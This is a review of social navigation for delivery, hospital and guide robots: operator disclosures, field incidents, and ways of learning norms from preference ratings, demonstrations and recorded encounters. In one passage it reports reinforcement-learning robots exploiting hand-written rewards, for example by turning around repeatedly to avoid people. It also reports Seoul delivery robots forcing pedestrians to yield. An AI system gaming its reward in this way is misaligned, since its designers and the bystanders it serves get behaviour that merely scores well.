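# Social norms in robot navigation: what field deployments of sidewalk, hospital and guide robots show

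## Which robots work among the public, and what controls their behaviour

Social robot navigation is the study of how robots move through places people are using. A robot navigates socially when it reaches its destination safely and in a way the people around it find acceptable. Much of this depends on social norms, the shared expectations about who gives way, how close to pass and where to wait. Researchers have studied the problem mainly in laboratories and offices and on campuses. Companies now run thousands of delivery robots on ordinary streets, and a smaller number of robots carry supplies through hospitals or guide visitors around public buildings.

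If a delivery robot 55 centimetres wide keeps to one edge of a 1.5-metre pavement, it leaves 95 centimetres for an oncoming pedestrian. A pedestrian half a metre across the shoulders who keeps to the other edge will clear the robot by 45 centimetres, which is closer than most strangers choose to pass. To avoid passing that closely, one of them has to stop, move into the road or wait where the pavement widens. Two pedestrians would usually solve this by glancing at each other and turning their shoulders slightly.

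Cheon and Shin (2025), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, spent a week in each of two Seoul districts walking alongside commercial delivery robots. Pedestrians consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved to avoid anyone. Instead, a robot would sound a car horn or play a recording of a woman saying, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." In the busier district, few pedestrians looked down, so near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps were frequent. Cheon and Shin call these findings partial because their paper mainly sets out a method, but the pattern held in both districts.

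Other norms apply on the same short trip. If two friends stop to talk, the robot has to go round them, because people do not normally walk through a conversation. A robot that only detects bodies would treat a queue outside a bakery as an obstacle, though everyone in the queue knows where it ends. At the restaurant, the robot has to wait for its order without blocking a doorway or kerb ramp. The people it meets along the way are bystanders, meaning that they did not order, operate or choose the robot. Anything they do to let it through, such as stepping aside, slowing down or moving a chair, is accommodation.

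### Eight principles

Francis, Pérez-D’Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, tried to pin the idea down after a 2022 symposium at which researchers turned out to hold quite different views of it. On their definition, a socially navigating robot achieves its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, and perhaps improves. That is a demanding standard. Taken literally, a robot falls short whenever a pedestrian minds having to step aside, even if nothing touches anyone. They break the standard into eight principles:

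- Safety: do no harm to people, other robots or the surroundings.
- Comfort: cause no annoyance or stress. Speed and jerky motion matter here, and so does distance. The 45-centimetre gap on the pavement is the outer edge of what research on personal space calls "intimate" distance, and "personal" distance runs out to 1.2 metres.
- Legibility: move so that others can tell what the robot will do next, for instance which side of a corridor it means to take.
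- Politeness: do not cut people off, and give a warning such as "on your left" where a narrow corridor forces a close pass.
- Social competency: follow local conventions, such as keeping left or right, even where neither side is more efficient.
- Understanding other agents: predict where people are heading, and notice whether two of them are in conversation.
- Proactivity: break deadlocks, for example by inviting a person to enter the lift first.
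- Response to context: work out which of the other seven matters most in the present situation.

Francis and colleagues treat the first seven as objectives that a robot pursues alongside its main task, with context setting their weights. In symbols, the robot would choose the path with the lowest value of

J = J_task + w₁(c)·J₁ + … + w₇(c)·J₇

where each Jᵢ measures how badly a path violates principle i, and the weights w depend on the context c. A robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor puts little weight on politeness. A delivery robot should arguably keep further from people than a guide robot does. Local culture shifts the weights as well.

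The formula simplifies the problem. The principles overlap, since a legible robot is probably also a safer one, and they conflict, since a robot that always yields may never get through a busy doorway. There is also no agreed unit for politeness. An engineer can set the weights, a learning system can infer them from data, or a person watching through the robot's camera can use their own judgement on the spot. For most robots now in service, outsiders do not know which of these methods is used when.

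### Three families of robot

Sidewalk delivery robots are insulated boxes on wheels. The current model from Serve Robotics, a US company that began as a project inside the delivery firm Postmates, holds four large pizzas and has a top speed of 11 miles per hour (18 km/h), according to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2025. That is more than three times walking pace, though the robot does not usually go that fast in a crowd. Coco Robotics, a Californian rival, launched a model in February 2026 that also uses roads and bike lanes where the law allows. It reaches 13 miles per hour there and goes much slower on pavements, according to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026). The bystanders are whoever is on the pavement, including wheelchair users, parents with pushchairs and people walking dogs. Most have had no instruction, and an encounter may last a few seconds.

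Hospital delivery robots are often bigger. Moxi, made by Diligent Robotics of Austin, is 5 feet (1.5 metres) tall, weighs 300 pounds (136 kilograms) and has one arm, according to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* It carries medicines, laboratory samples and light supplies along corridors, through badge-controlled doors and in lifts, generally at indoor walking pace or slower. Patients and visitors are bystanders, but nurses are harder to classify because they meet the robot every shift, sending it on one errand and walking round it during the next. Where a robot waits also matters more indoors. One nurse told Proof News that Moxi had followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her in a corner until it got off.

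Guide robots lead visitors through museums, shopping malls, airports and public offices. They are usually between waist height and adult height, with a screen or a face, and they cannot go much faster than the visitors they lead. Those visitors have chosen to follow the robot and want it close, but bystanders have to get past both the robot and the person or family behind it.

Delivery fleets are the easiest to count. The largest belongs to Starship Technologies, founded in Estonia in 2014. The company's *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries: the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland, Sweden, Finland, Estonia, the Czech Republic and the United States. In June 2026 Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would wind down its service on US university campuses and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery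 delivery in European and American cities. About two-fifths of the fleet is leaving what its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, called "closed, controlled environments" for open streets. The move is a large, unplanned test of whether behaviour developed in one setting transfers to another, although Starship's robots had already driven in European towns for years.

In March, Serve Robotics (2026) reported that it had 2,000 robots deployed in 20 cities across six metropolitan areas at the end of 2025. Kataria (2026), in *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*, reported that Serve was in 44 cities in 14 states by the end of the first quarter of 2026. Serve bought Diligent in January, so hospitals probably account for part of that increase. For the second quarter, Serve Robotics (2026) reported that an average of 792 robots made deliveries each day, indoors and outdoors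 combined, which is under 40% of the 2,000 it had counted as deployed.

Coco has built more than 1,000 robots, according to Musa (2026) in *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations*. It operates in American cities including Los Angeles, Chicago and Miami, and started in London with the food platform Deliveroo in autumn 2026. Browning (2026), in *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*, names Canary Wharf as the first site, with Milton Keynes, Leeds, Stockton-on-Tees, Nottingham and Trafford to follow. Diligent told Proof News that it had deployed nearly 100 Moxi robots to more than 25 hospital systems since 2019. It is less clear how many are still running. Proof News asked 14 hospitals, of which five confirmed that they were still using the robots and the others did not reply. There is no obvious equivalent count for guide robots.

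### The parts of a fielded robot

A robot's behaviour on that 1.5-metre pavement depends partly on a decision made before it leaves the depot about where it may go. Jones reports that Coco's robots spend about a week driving around a new city to map pavements, kerb ramps and obstacles such as poles and construction sites. Serve restricts its robots to an "operational design domain", the set of places and conditions for which it has validated the system. Route choice is also a social decision, because a robot kept off narrow streets never has to negotiate with pedestrians there. Observers who see it only on wide pavements may therefore overestimate how well it behaves around people.

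As the robot moves, perception software turns readings from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and other sensors into a description of the scene. Serve says its models identify pavement surfaces, doorways, traffic signals, pedestrians and vehicles, among other things. The models also predict where moving people and vehicles will go next. A path planner then compares possible paths and speeds and picks one. In a conventional design, engineers write the criteria for that choice.

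A learned policy can replace some or all of the planner. A policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into movement, and here it is a neural network fitted to examples. FlowPilot, built at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), plans the next four seconds of movement from one camera and a satellite position. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained it on 300 hours of people steering 281 sidewalk robots remotely, then tuned it on human corrections. Such a system doesn't need code that specifies a passing distance, and any norm the robot follows is implicit in how the remote drivers steered.

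An emergency layer and a remote operator can also overrule the planner. The emergency layer stops the robot when something is too close, and on Serve's robots it overrides even a human's command. The remote operator is a person who monitors or steers the robot from elsewhere.

When a robot slows to let a pedestrian pass, the pedestrian cannot tell from watching it what made it yield. The behaviour has at least three possible sources. An engineer may have written a rule to slow down near people, a neural network may have learned to yield from recordings, or a remote operator may have pressed a brake key.

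### What the operators disclose

Serve has published the most, and most of it concerns engineered rules. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026), written by the company's head of safety, lists proximity rules, lower speeds near blind corners and in heavy foot traffic, and a rule-based guardrail that keeps the robot within set limits. Some of the design work is meant to make the robot's movements legible. Serve's staff noticed that pedestrians judge the robot's direction by watching its wheels pivot, and the steering makes that pivot easy to see. The robot brakes at about half the acceleration of gravity, to match what people expect of other traffic. Once the brakes engage, it stops in about 2.5 metres from 11 miles per hour and about 20 centimetres from walking pace, so a speed rule in effect also sets a passing distance. Streeter gives no figures for the proximity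 rules.

Streeter's account of the learned part is harder to interpret. It describes combining "end-to-end learning" with rule-based constraints, and end-to-end usually means that a single network turns sensor readings into motion. But the next sentence says that learned models power perception while a "risk-based representation" informs navigation. If learning stops at perception, the network recognises pedestrians but does not determine how much room to leave them. Serve does seem to be moving toward more learning. Robotics 24/7's *Serve Robotics acquires Vayu Robotics* (2025) reported that Serve bought the start-up Vayu in August 2025 to speed its adoption of end-to-end autonomy, and its chip supplier NVIDIA says that large pretrained models are being integrated with Serve's existing software. An outsider cannot tell whether learned models or rules currently decide when a robot should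 yield.

Serve is fairly open about how its remote help works but does not say how much its robots receive. Supervisors assist at some road crossings and when a robot is stuck, and one supervisor can oversee several deliveries. Serve calls this Level 4 autonomy, a car-industry term for a vehicle that needs no human driver within defined conditions. The term does not describe where the robot's driving style came from.

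Coco started with people steering its robots. In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, Zhou (2025), the company's chief AI scientist, wrote that teleoperators monitor the robots and step in when a situation is uncertain. Zhou also set out plans to learn from fleet video, simulation and those interventions, but described much of this as a goal or work in progress. Four months later, Coco Robotics (2026) presented its new robot as the shift from human guidance to "full autonomy". The company still used remote operators, however, and a decision by one of them contributed to a crash the following month.

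This group also produced the closest thing to public evidence of a learned passing norm on a commercial robot. Zhou is also a professor at UCLA. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on Coco's teleoperation recordings. In a research demonstration, a Coco robot running the policy adjusted its path to yield to oncoming pedestrians. Neither the project's page nor Coco's launch announcement states that the delivery fleet runs this policy.

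In April, Starship announced that its robots had travelled 22 million kilometres and made about 200 million road crossings. It said this experience feeds a "continuous learning loop" for perception, navigation and safety, and that the robots work "without active human supervision". The announcement does not explain how a robot decides who goes first on a narrow pavement, or how often a person helps from a distance. Diligent's founders came from academic research on social robots and set out to build machines that could manage busy hallways. Serve's filing, which now covers Moxi, says the robot navigates using onboard sensors and AI, but gives no rule for who yields in a corridor. Some robots also had human help on site. A nurse at one hospital near Seattle told Proof News that Moxi eventually needed a handler to walk with it, and in one of the Seoul districts a company employee watched the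 robots from a distance.

### Why a smooth pass or a crash proves little about a learned norm

To take hypothetical figures, if a learned policy mishandled one encounter in fifty, and braking rules, remote operators and alert pedestrians made up for all but one in a hundred of those mistakes, an observer would see one bad encounter in 5,000. The service would deserve its good record, but the policy would still be poor at what it was trained to do. Seoul is a harder case because pedestrians there did nearly all the avoiding. A robot that hardly ever gives way can complete its trips without incident as long as people keep moving out of its path.

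A robot's performance also depends on where it operates. Lichtenberg (2025), covering a talk by Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun, reported that the company's robots had trouble adjusting when they moved from the West Coast to the East Coast. If a robot later does well in the new city, the policy may have carried over, or staff may have redrawn the map, lowered a speed limit or put more supervisors on shift. According to Streeter, Serve studies each city and launches in stages, which is sensible but makes the cause of any success harder to isolate.

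Failures are just as ambiguous. When two robots broke bus-shelter glass in Chicago in March 2026, Serve blamed three sensors failing at once and Coco blamed dim light and a remote operator's choice of route, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). Serve then slowed its robots near shelters, which is an engineered rule. At the end of August, a cluster of Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement. Coco said an error had made several of them reroute at the same moment as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The companies have an interest in these explanations, but if they are even roughly right, none of the three events involved a learned norm about people. The cause makes no difference to someone trying to get past with a pushchair, and for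 them the whole system is the right thing to judge. A log of which component issued each command, or a trial that changes only the policy, would settle the narrower question of whether learned norms transfer.

Researchers who run their own robots know what software is running and can swap one policy for another in controlled tests. The results therefore bear directly on learned norms, but the participants have agreed to take part and are usually expecting a robot. Field trials of guide robots can keep some of that control while adding real crowds. Street video of commercial robots records people who weren't expecting one. It can show who moved first and what happened next, but not why the robot acted as it did. Path measurements can show how much people accommodate a robot, in centimetres of detour or seconds of clearance, if there is a fair estimate of how they would have walked without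 it.

Workplace studies in hospitals follow the same staff for weeks or months, long enough for the novelty to wear off and for staff to develop workarounds. Interviews and surveys can reach people who are missing from observed encounters because they now cross the road to avoid robots. Online videos disproportionately show dramatic events. Incident and complaint records include rare harms that no trial is large enough to observe, but they seldom give the number of uneventful trips or identify whether software, a sensor or a person made the decision.

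## How robots learn norms from ratings, demonstrations and recorded encounters

Researchers teach robots how to behave around people in three main ways. They ask raters to choose between clips of robots, record people doing the same task well, or record robots meeting people and learn from how the people react. All three methods address the shortcomings of an older one, in which an engineer expresses the norm as a number.

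In reinforcement learning, a robot improves its policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, using a reward function that scores its actions. Several crowd-navigation systems published between 2017 and 2020 used similar hand-written rewards. The robot earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.25 for a collision. It lost up to 0.1 for coming within 20 centimetres of someone, depending on the distance, and everything else scored zero. These rewards don't penalise a robot for passing a stranger at 25 centimetres or driving between two friends who are talking. In *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Wang, Wang and Min (2022) noted that robots also learn to exploit such rewards, for example by frequently turning 180 degrees to stay clear of people.

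Some researchers still write rewards by hand. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a discomfort cost that varies continuously across the personal-space zones around each nearby person. This is more refined than a single threshold, but it has not yet been tested on a real robot or in a study of human preferences.

### Preference learning

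Preference learning uses comparisons because most people find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to score either one. A rater watches two short clips of a robot moving among people and picks the better one or calls it a tie. A neural network called a reward model then learns to score clips so that the preferred ones come out higher. The robot's navigation policy is then trained in simulation, with the reward model scoring it in place of the rater.

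To fit the reward model, researchers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Here R_A is the reward model's score for clip A, summed over every moment of the clip. Suppose the robot slows down and passes wide in clip A, which scores 3, and cuts in front of someone in clip B, which scores 2. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

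Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, and picking B changes the network's scores more. If 100 raters saw this pair and 73 chose A, a gap of about 1 between the two scores would give the lowest total penalty.

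When a reward model is trained on comparisons between clips, only the differences between their scores matter, so it can rank two clips without any standard for whether either is acceptable. The size of the gap depends on how consistently raters agree, not on how strongly they feel. If every rater slightly prefers clip A, the gap grows large. If half of them want the robot to pass quickly and half want it to wait, the gap is zero even though every rater has a preference, and training the policy on these scores favors neither behavior.

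Wang and Min's group introduced this method to social navigation in 2022 with a system called FAPL. Ten students and professionals in robotics made 1,500 comparisons between clips of about 15 seconds. The clips came from a simulator that shows the robot and the people as circles in an empty space of 22 by 20 metres. The researchers added 500 demonstrations they had driven themselves with a keyboard, so that the raters would have some good behaviour to choose from. The software picked the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain, so that each answer would be more informative.

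The simulated people avoided each other but could not see the robot. The researchers chose this setting to keep the policy from learning to barge ahead and make everyone yield, which is roughly what happened with the delivery robots in Seoul. The raters therefore never saw anyone step aside for the robot, so the reward model had no such behavior to score.

In simulated tests with 15 people, FAPL spent 4.8% of the time within 30 centimetres of someone, compared with 25.1% for the earlier learned system that did best on that measure. Wang and colleagues then asked 10 people, with an average age of about 22, to walk to assigned goals in a controlled open space of 23 by 16 metres while a real robot crossed it. The participants did not know which of three policies controlled the robot. Those who came within 60 centimetres of it for more than two seconds rated FAPL clearly higher for comfort and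 naturalness. One liked that it "turned right to give me enough space". People who stayed further away reported much less difference in comfort between the policies.

Only the policy changed between runs, so the comparison directly tests a learned norm. The benefit appeared in close passes, where norms matter most, which is encouraging, but the study had only 10 participants.

In a larger follow-up from the same laboratory, *NaviSTAR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 preferences from more than 10 supervisors and combined the learned reward with a new network for representing how people in a crowd affect one another. Eight participants rated real-robot runs from 1 to 5 for both comfort and naturalness, and the researchers added the two ratings and multiplied by 10, for a maximum score of 100. NaviSTAR averaged 93, compared with 89 for an older network with the learned reward,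 86 for the new network with a hand-written reward, and 80 for the older network with a hand-written reward.

The learned reward came with a gain of 7 points on the new network and 9 on the older one, while the new network added 4 to 6. The researchers changed the reinforcement-learning algorithm along with the reward, so the larger gain may not be due to the raters alone. The study also had only eight participants. If all of them counted equally, one person moving both answers by a single step would shift an average by 2.5 points.

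FAPL's reward model learned about comfort from the judgments of 10 roboticists, who watched silent, top-down clips of circles. A bystander has a very different view and can also hear the robot. In the FAPL trial, sudden stops made a noise that caught the attention of even distant people, which the reward model could not have learned from the clips. Researchers would need separate tests to find out whether ratings predict how people behave when they meet a robot.

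Later work has tried to make the comparisons more realistic. In *HALO* (2025), people answer yes-or-no questions about the view from the robot's own camera, such as whether the robot can turn left or is in immediate danger. The people in front of the robot still don't give ratings. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) addresses manoeuvres that can end well or badly depending on what a pedestrian does. Some raters may give a small chance of a bad outcome more weight than a simple average would. In simulation, a learner recovered a better reward when its assumptions about risk matched the rater's. The raters were also simulated, so we don't yet know which assumptions fit real people.

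Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) treat the subjectivity of human annotators as a source of bias, so in *SPLC* they replace human raters with software that labels each pair of clips by rule. If only one clip contains a collision, the label gives the other a 90% chance of being preferred. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot made more progress toward its goal gets about 70%. Time spent dangerously close to pedestrians changes that figure by less than 10 percentage points, so a robot that gained ground by brushing past people would still be preferred, with a label above 60%.

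For each of three training algorithms, Chen's team compared SPLC with a reward learned from human choices, following NaviSTAR, in 500 simulated tests per method. SPLC reached the goal more often with all three: 94.6% against 93.2%, 95.4% against 82.6%, and 90.6% against 62.2%. However, the tests measured arrivals, collisions, timeouts and travel time, which are close to the quantities behind SPLC's labels, so a reward built from collisions and progress ought to do well on them. The researchers also showed a small robot reaching its target past five real pedestrians, but they did not ask those pedestrians, or anyone else, whether it had been considerate. SPLC may well be a good way to get through a crowd, but it trains the robot on its designers' own ranking of priorities, which preference learning was supposed to replace.

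### Demonstrations

Demonstration data are recordings of people walking, or of people steering a robot, that a robot learns to imitate. The simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning. The recording pairs what the sensors detected at each instant with what the demonstrator did next. For example, the sensors might detect a person three metres ahead, and the demonstrator might slow down and bear right. A network learns to predict the action from the sensor readings, and the robot carries out the predicted action, so nobody has to define politeness for it.

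The recordings mostly contain situations that a competent demonstrator gets into. When a cloned policy drifts slightly off course, it receives observations that are missing from its training data, chooses worse actions and drifts further. The recordings may also include few or no collisions, in which case the policy learns little about what to do just before one.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer what the demonstrator was trading off. Suppose a path's score is its length in metres plus w for every second spent within a metre of someone, and lower scores are better. If a driver accepts an extra 0.6 metres to avoid two seconds of closeness, w must be at least 0.3. If the same driver refuses a detour of 1.5 metres for the same benefit, w is at most 0.75. An algorithm combines many such choices to estimate w, and a planner can then use the resulting score in places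 the driver never visited. Someone still has to choose which quantities the score includes, and a score based only on lengths and distances cannot produce a norm about conversations.

Data were scarce for a long time. An influential 2016 study of inverse reinforcement learning for social navigation, by Kretzschmar and colleagues, used about one hour of demonstrations. The *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, released by Karnan, Nair and colleagues in 2022, contains 8.7 hours. Four people, including two of the researchers, used a joystick to steer a four-legged robot and a wheeled one around the University of Texas at Austin. They covered 40 kilometres of pavements, roads, lawns and corridors at busy times, and drove near the football stadium on two match days.

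The drivers had recognisably different styles. Karnan's team trained a network to tell two of them apart from ten seconds of data recorded on a road both had driven, and it was right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Such differences are a problem for simple cloning. If one driver passes a stationary person on the left and another on the right, a network that minimises its average squared error will steer between the two paths, straight at the person.

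Karnan and colleagues cloned a policy from SCAND and tested it indoors on 14 people, who either stood in the robot's way or walked toward it. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated it 4.4 on average for being considerate and 4.7 for feeling safe. A standard planner with no social objective averaged 2.9 on both. The researchers said they expected this result, since the standard planner wasn't designed to be considerate. The test shows that cloning can produce basic avoidance from a few hours of data, at least in uncluttered encounters with one person.

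The norms in SCAND are those of four drivers on one American campus. Karnan's team warned that the recordings might contain local habits, such as keeping right and overtaking on the left. The driver also walked about two metres behind the robot throughout. Some pedestrians may have reacted to the driver, so a policy that copies the driver's manoeuvres learns from the room people gave the pair, which may differ from the room they would give a robot alone.

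Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues raised this uncertainty about handlers in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023) and collected their data without a robot. For their dataset, MuSoHu, demonstrators walked wearing a helmet fitted with a laser scanner, cameras and microphones. The dataset held about 20 hours and 100 kilometres of walking by 13 people, recorded on the George Mason University campus and around Washington, DC, including a shopping centre and the National Mall. Demonstrators often walked the same route three times, in casual, neutral and rushed manners, so that a robot could learn how context changes speed and distance.

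MuSoHu records norms between people. When a demonstrator met someone in a corridor, the other person could read the demonstrator's gaze and shoulders, and probably expected both of them to move aside a little. A robot can copy the demonstrator's path but usually cannot turn its shoulders as a person would. People may also respond differently to a robot. Someone who would share a sidestep with a stranger might wait for the robot to move aside, or might do all the moving themselves. A passing distance that worked between two people could therefore be wrong for a robot, even if the robot reproduces it perfectly.

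The recordings also match robots imperfectly, because the scanner sat higher than on most robots, its readings moved up and down with every step, and wheels cannot do everything that legs can. As a first check, Nguyen and colleagues trained a policy on 10 of their roughly 300 recordings and ran it on a wheeled vehicle and a four-legged robot. Both avoided collisions, which shows that the data are usable on a robot but is very weak evidence that the policy learned social norms. Coverage was also uneven, with 210 labeled instances of walking against the flow of people and only five of waiting in line, so a robot trained on the recordings would get little help with queuing.

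*MUSON* (2025) uses MuSoHu's footage from eight kinds of public place, including streets, supermarkets and malls, and adds labels for what a robot should do at each moment and why. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) nevertheless concluded that real-world datasets lack scale and variety in their social interactions.

Current systems build large training sets by combining many sources. Guo, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba's Amap division and Zhejiang University assembled about 7 million training samples for *SocialNav* (2025), which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. Two million of the samples are paths reconstructed from internet videos of cities, 1.7 million come from simulation, and 340,000 come from real robots, partly through the SCAND dataset. Annotators marked where a pedestrian may walk in another 1.2 million, and an AI model wrote 825,000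 explanations of navigation decisions. Most of the rest are general questions about images.

SocialNav uses a vision-language model to interpret the scene and a second network to plan the next five waypoints. The second network represents a range of plausible paths instead of one average, which helps it learn from drivers who pass on different sides. The researchers also simulated starts that were off course and facing the wrong way, so that the policy would learn to recover. They added reinforcement learning after the imitation stages because they thought imitation alone was too superficial to capture the reasons behind a norm.

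The reward in that last stage has a social term and three smaller aims: staying close to an expert path, moving smoothly and making progress. The social term is

R_social = 2 / (1 + exp(−(d − d_expert) / 0.5))

where d is the robot's average distance, in metres, from the nearest ground where it should not be, and d_expert is the same distance for the expert path. Matching the expert earns 1.0. Staying half a metre further away earns 1.46, and straying half a metre closer earns 0.54.

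The ground to avoid includes traffic lanes, cycle lanes, lawns and flower beds. In the simulated city used for this stage, surface labels determine where the robot may go, and the expert is a shortest-path algorithm that follows the middle of the walkable routes. The social term therefore rewards the robot for keeping to the pavement but doesn't account for the pedestrians on it. Staying off flower beds is a social norm that a delivery robot needs to follow, but SocialNav must have learned anything it knows about who gives way mainly from the earlier imitation stages.

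On a simulated benchmark of nine new places, SocialNav reached 86.1% of its goals, and the strongest competitor, CityWalker, reached 47.8%. A run with up to two collisions still counted as a success. Compliance, the share of distance travelled on permitted ground, was 82.5% for SocialNav and 36.1% for CityWalker. Failed runs count as zero in that measure, so much of the difference comes from SocialNav reaching the goal more often. Dividing compliance by the success rate gives about 96% for SocialNav's successful runs and 76% for CityWalker's. The social term seems to improve compliance, since the same calculation gives about 72% for SocialNav without it.

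The supplement to *SocialNav* describes simulated pedestrians who numbered at most six per 100 metres of path and never cooperated with the robot. Like FAPL's invisible robot, uncooperative pedestrians stop a policy from relying on people to get out of its way. But the simulation also leaves out the mutual adjustment that lets two strangers pass on a narrow pavement.

Guo and colleagues then ran a four-legged robot at a street crossing, in an office park and in a shopping mall, which are much closer to where commercial robots work than a laboratory is. SocialNav completed 51 of 60 trips and CityWalker completed 37. For these trips, they reported the success rate but no ratings from the people the robot passed. They acknowledge that their reward is hand-crafted and leave a broader range of human conventions to future work.

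FlowPilot, from He and colleagues, also learns from human demonstrations, with more than 30 times as much recorded driving as SCAND. Its remote drivers could react only to what appeared on their screens, so they probably didn't adjust their steering when a pedestrian behind the robot was irritated.

### Recorded encounters

A robot whose path looks polite can still force people to change theirs. In *SACSoN*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained a robot to reduce this effect directly. They measured it as the counterfactual perturbation, the difference between a person's path near the moving robot and the path the person would otherwise have taken. Nobody can observe both paths in the same encounter, so the researchers needed a model to predict them and many encounters to train it on.

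Two small robots on Roomba vacuum-cleaner bases collected the HuRoN dataset while driving themselves around five office environments in three university buildings. Over 24 days of recording, they gathered 75 hours of data and more than 4,000 interactions with people. When a robot got stuck, it could call a remote operator. For half of the dataset, the robot steered toward people, because a robot that keeps its distance records few reactions. The university's human-subjects committee determined that the project did not meet the federal definition of research with human subjects.

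The predictor takes a person's recent path, the robot's recent path and the robot's planned movement, and estimates where the person will walk over the next eight time steps. During training, the researchers ran it twice for each encounter, once with the robot's actual plan and once with the robot stopping where it was. The training objective compares the results:

J_cp = (1/N) × Σ ‖h_stop,i − h_go,i‖²

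Here h_stop,i is the person's predicted position at step i if the robot stops, h_go,i is the predicted position if it proceeds, and N is the number of steps. If the two predictions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres apart over four steps, the squared distances are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, and J_cp is their mean, 0.075 square metres. A steady gap of 0.25 metres has the same average distance but gives only 0.0625, because squaring puts more weight on large disturbances. Because J_cp compares positions at each step, it captures slowing down as well as stepping aside.

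The predictor is a neural network, so the training algorithm can work backward through it to calculate how a slightly slower speed or wider turn would change the person's predicted path, then adjust the policy accordingly. Training on J_cp alone would produce a robot that never moves, because a stopped robot scores exactly zero. The full objective therefore adds terms for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and a penalty for entering a person's space.

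That penalty is another hand-written norm. It applies when the robot's predicted position comes within 70 centimetres of the person's, a threshold that allows 45 centimetres for personal space and 25 for the robot. The penalty would be zero on the 1.5-metre pavement, where the centres of robot and pedestrian are almost a metre apart as they pass.

Hirose and colleagues ran 15 trials in three real environments and asked pedestrians to walk around the robot. The complete system reached its goal every time and hit a pedestrian once. A policy trained with the same objectives, but only on the half of HuRoN in which the robot did not seek people out, reached 67% of its goals and hit pedestrians eight times. An earlier system without the two social objectives reached 80% and hit pedestrians 20 times. The complete system spent 58 seconds inside people's personal space, compared with about 85 for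 either alternative. In a separate study, 17 people from a campus, most of them students, preferred the complete system on all four questions.

The comparison between the two halves of HuRoN is cleaner, and it suggests that a robot needs to have recorded close encounters to handle them. It is harder to tell how much J_cp contributed, because the earlier system lacked both J_cp and the personal-space penalty, and either could account for the drop from 20 collisions. The trials also did not measure how far people deviated from their paths, which the researchers had set out to reduce.

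The policy learns from how people in those buildings moved, without any ratings, and the researchers themselves chose the principle that a robot should disturb people as little as possible. That principle suits a delivery robot better than a guide robot, whose purpose is to change where its visitors walk. The choice of baseline also matters, because a robot that stops in the middle of a corridor gets a perfect score even if everyone has to walk round it, and measurements have shown that a stationary robot alters people's paths.

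During training, J_cp considered only the nearest moving person, so two friends standing and talking did not count. Hirose's team acknowledged that HuRoN lacks complex scenes with groups and covers only office buildings. J_cp also measures only changes in movement that the robot can observe. A person who is annoyed but keeps walking as before scores zero, and someone who heard the robot coming and took another corridor does not appear in the data.

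## Controlled tests of whether comfort ratings predict real encounters

A reward model trained on raters' choices is only useful if those choices match how people respond when they meet the robot. Researchers could test this by asking raters to rank several policies from clips, running the same policies among people who were not expecting a robot, and checking whether the ranking held. Nobody appears to have published this full test for robot navigation, but several recent experiments cover parts of it.

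### Overhead and first-person views

Raters often see the robot from above, as FAPL's ten roboticists did. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the viewpoint matters. At the University of Bonn, 24 people with an average age of 27 watched in virtual-reality headsets as a robot met two groups of three pedestrians walking towards each other. They saw the encounter from overhead, from the position of the pedestrian nearest the robot, and from that of one further away. The robot passed 95 centimetres from the near pedestrian and about 2.5 metres from the far one.

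The robot followed a path from a conventional planner, followed one from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or followed the learned path and nodded at the participant on the way. Each participant saw all nine combinations of viewpoint and robot behaviour. After each one, they rated the robot on seven-point scales for sociability (warm, trustworthy, likeable, friendly) and disturbance (scary, creepy, uncanny, weird).

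Averaged over the three versions, disturbance was about 2.7 from the near pedestrian's position and 2.3 from overhead, a moderate and statistically significant difference (0.45 standard deviations, p = 0.036). The ratings stayed in the lower half of the scale, so the robot was somewhat unpleasant from the near position but hardly frightening. Disturbance from the far pedestrian's position was 2.2, almost the same as from overhead, so being inside the scene made little difference by itself. The overhead view was a fair guide to the experience of someone 2.5 metres away, but it understated the reaction of the person the robot passed most closely.

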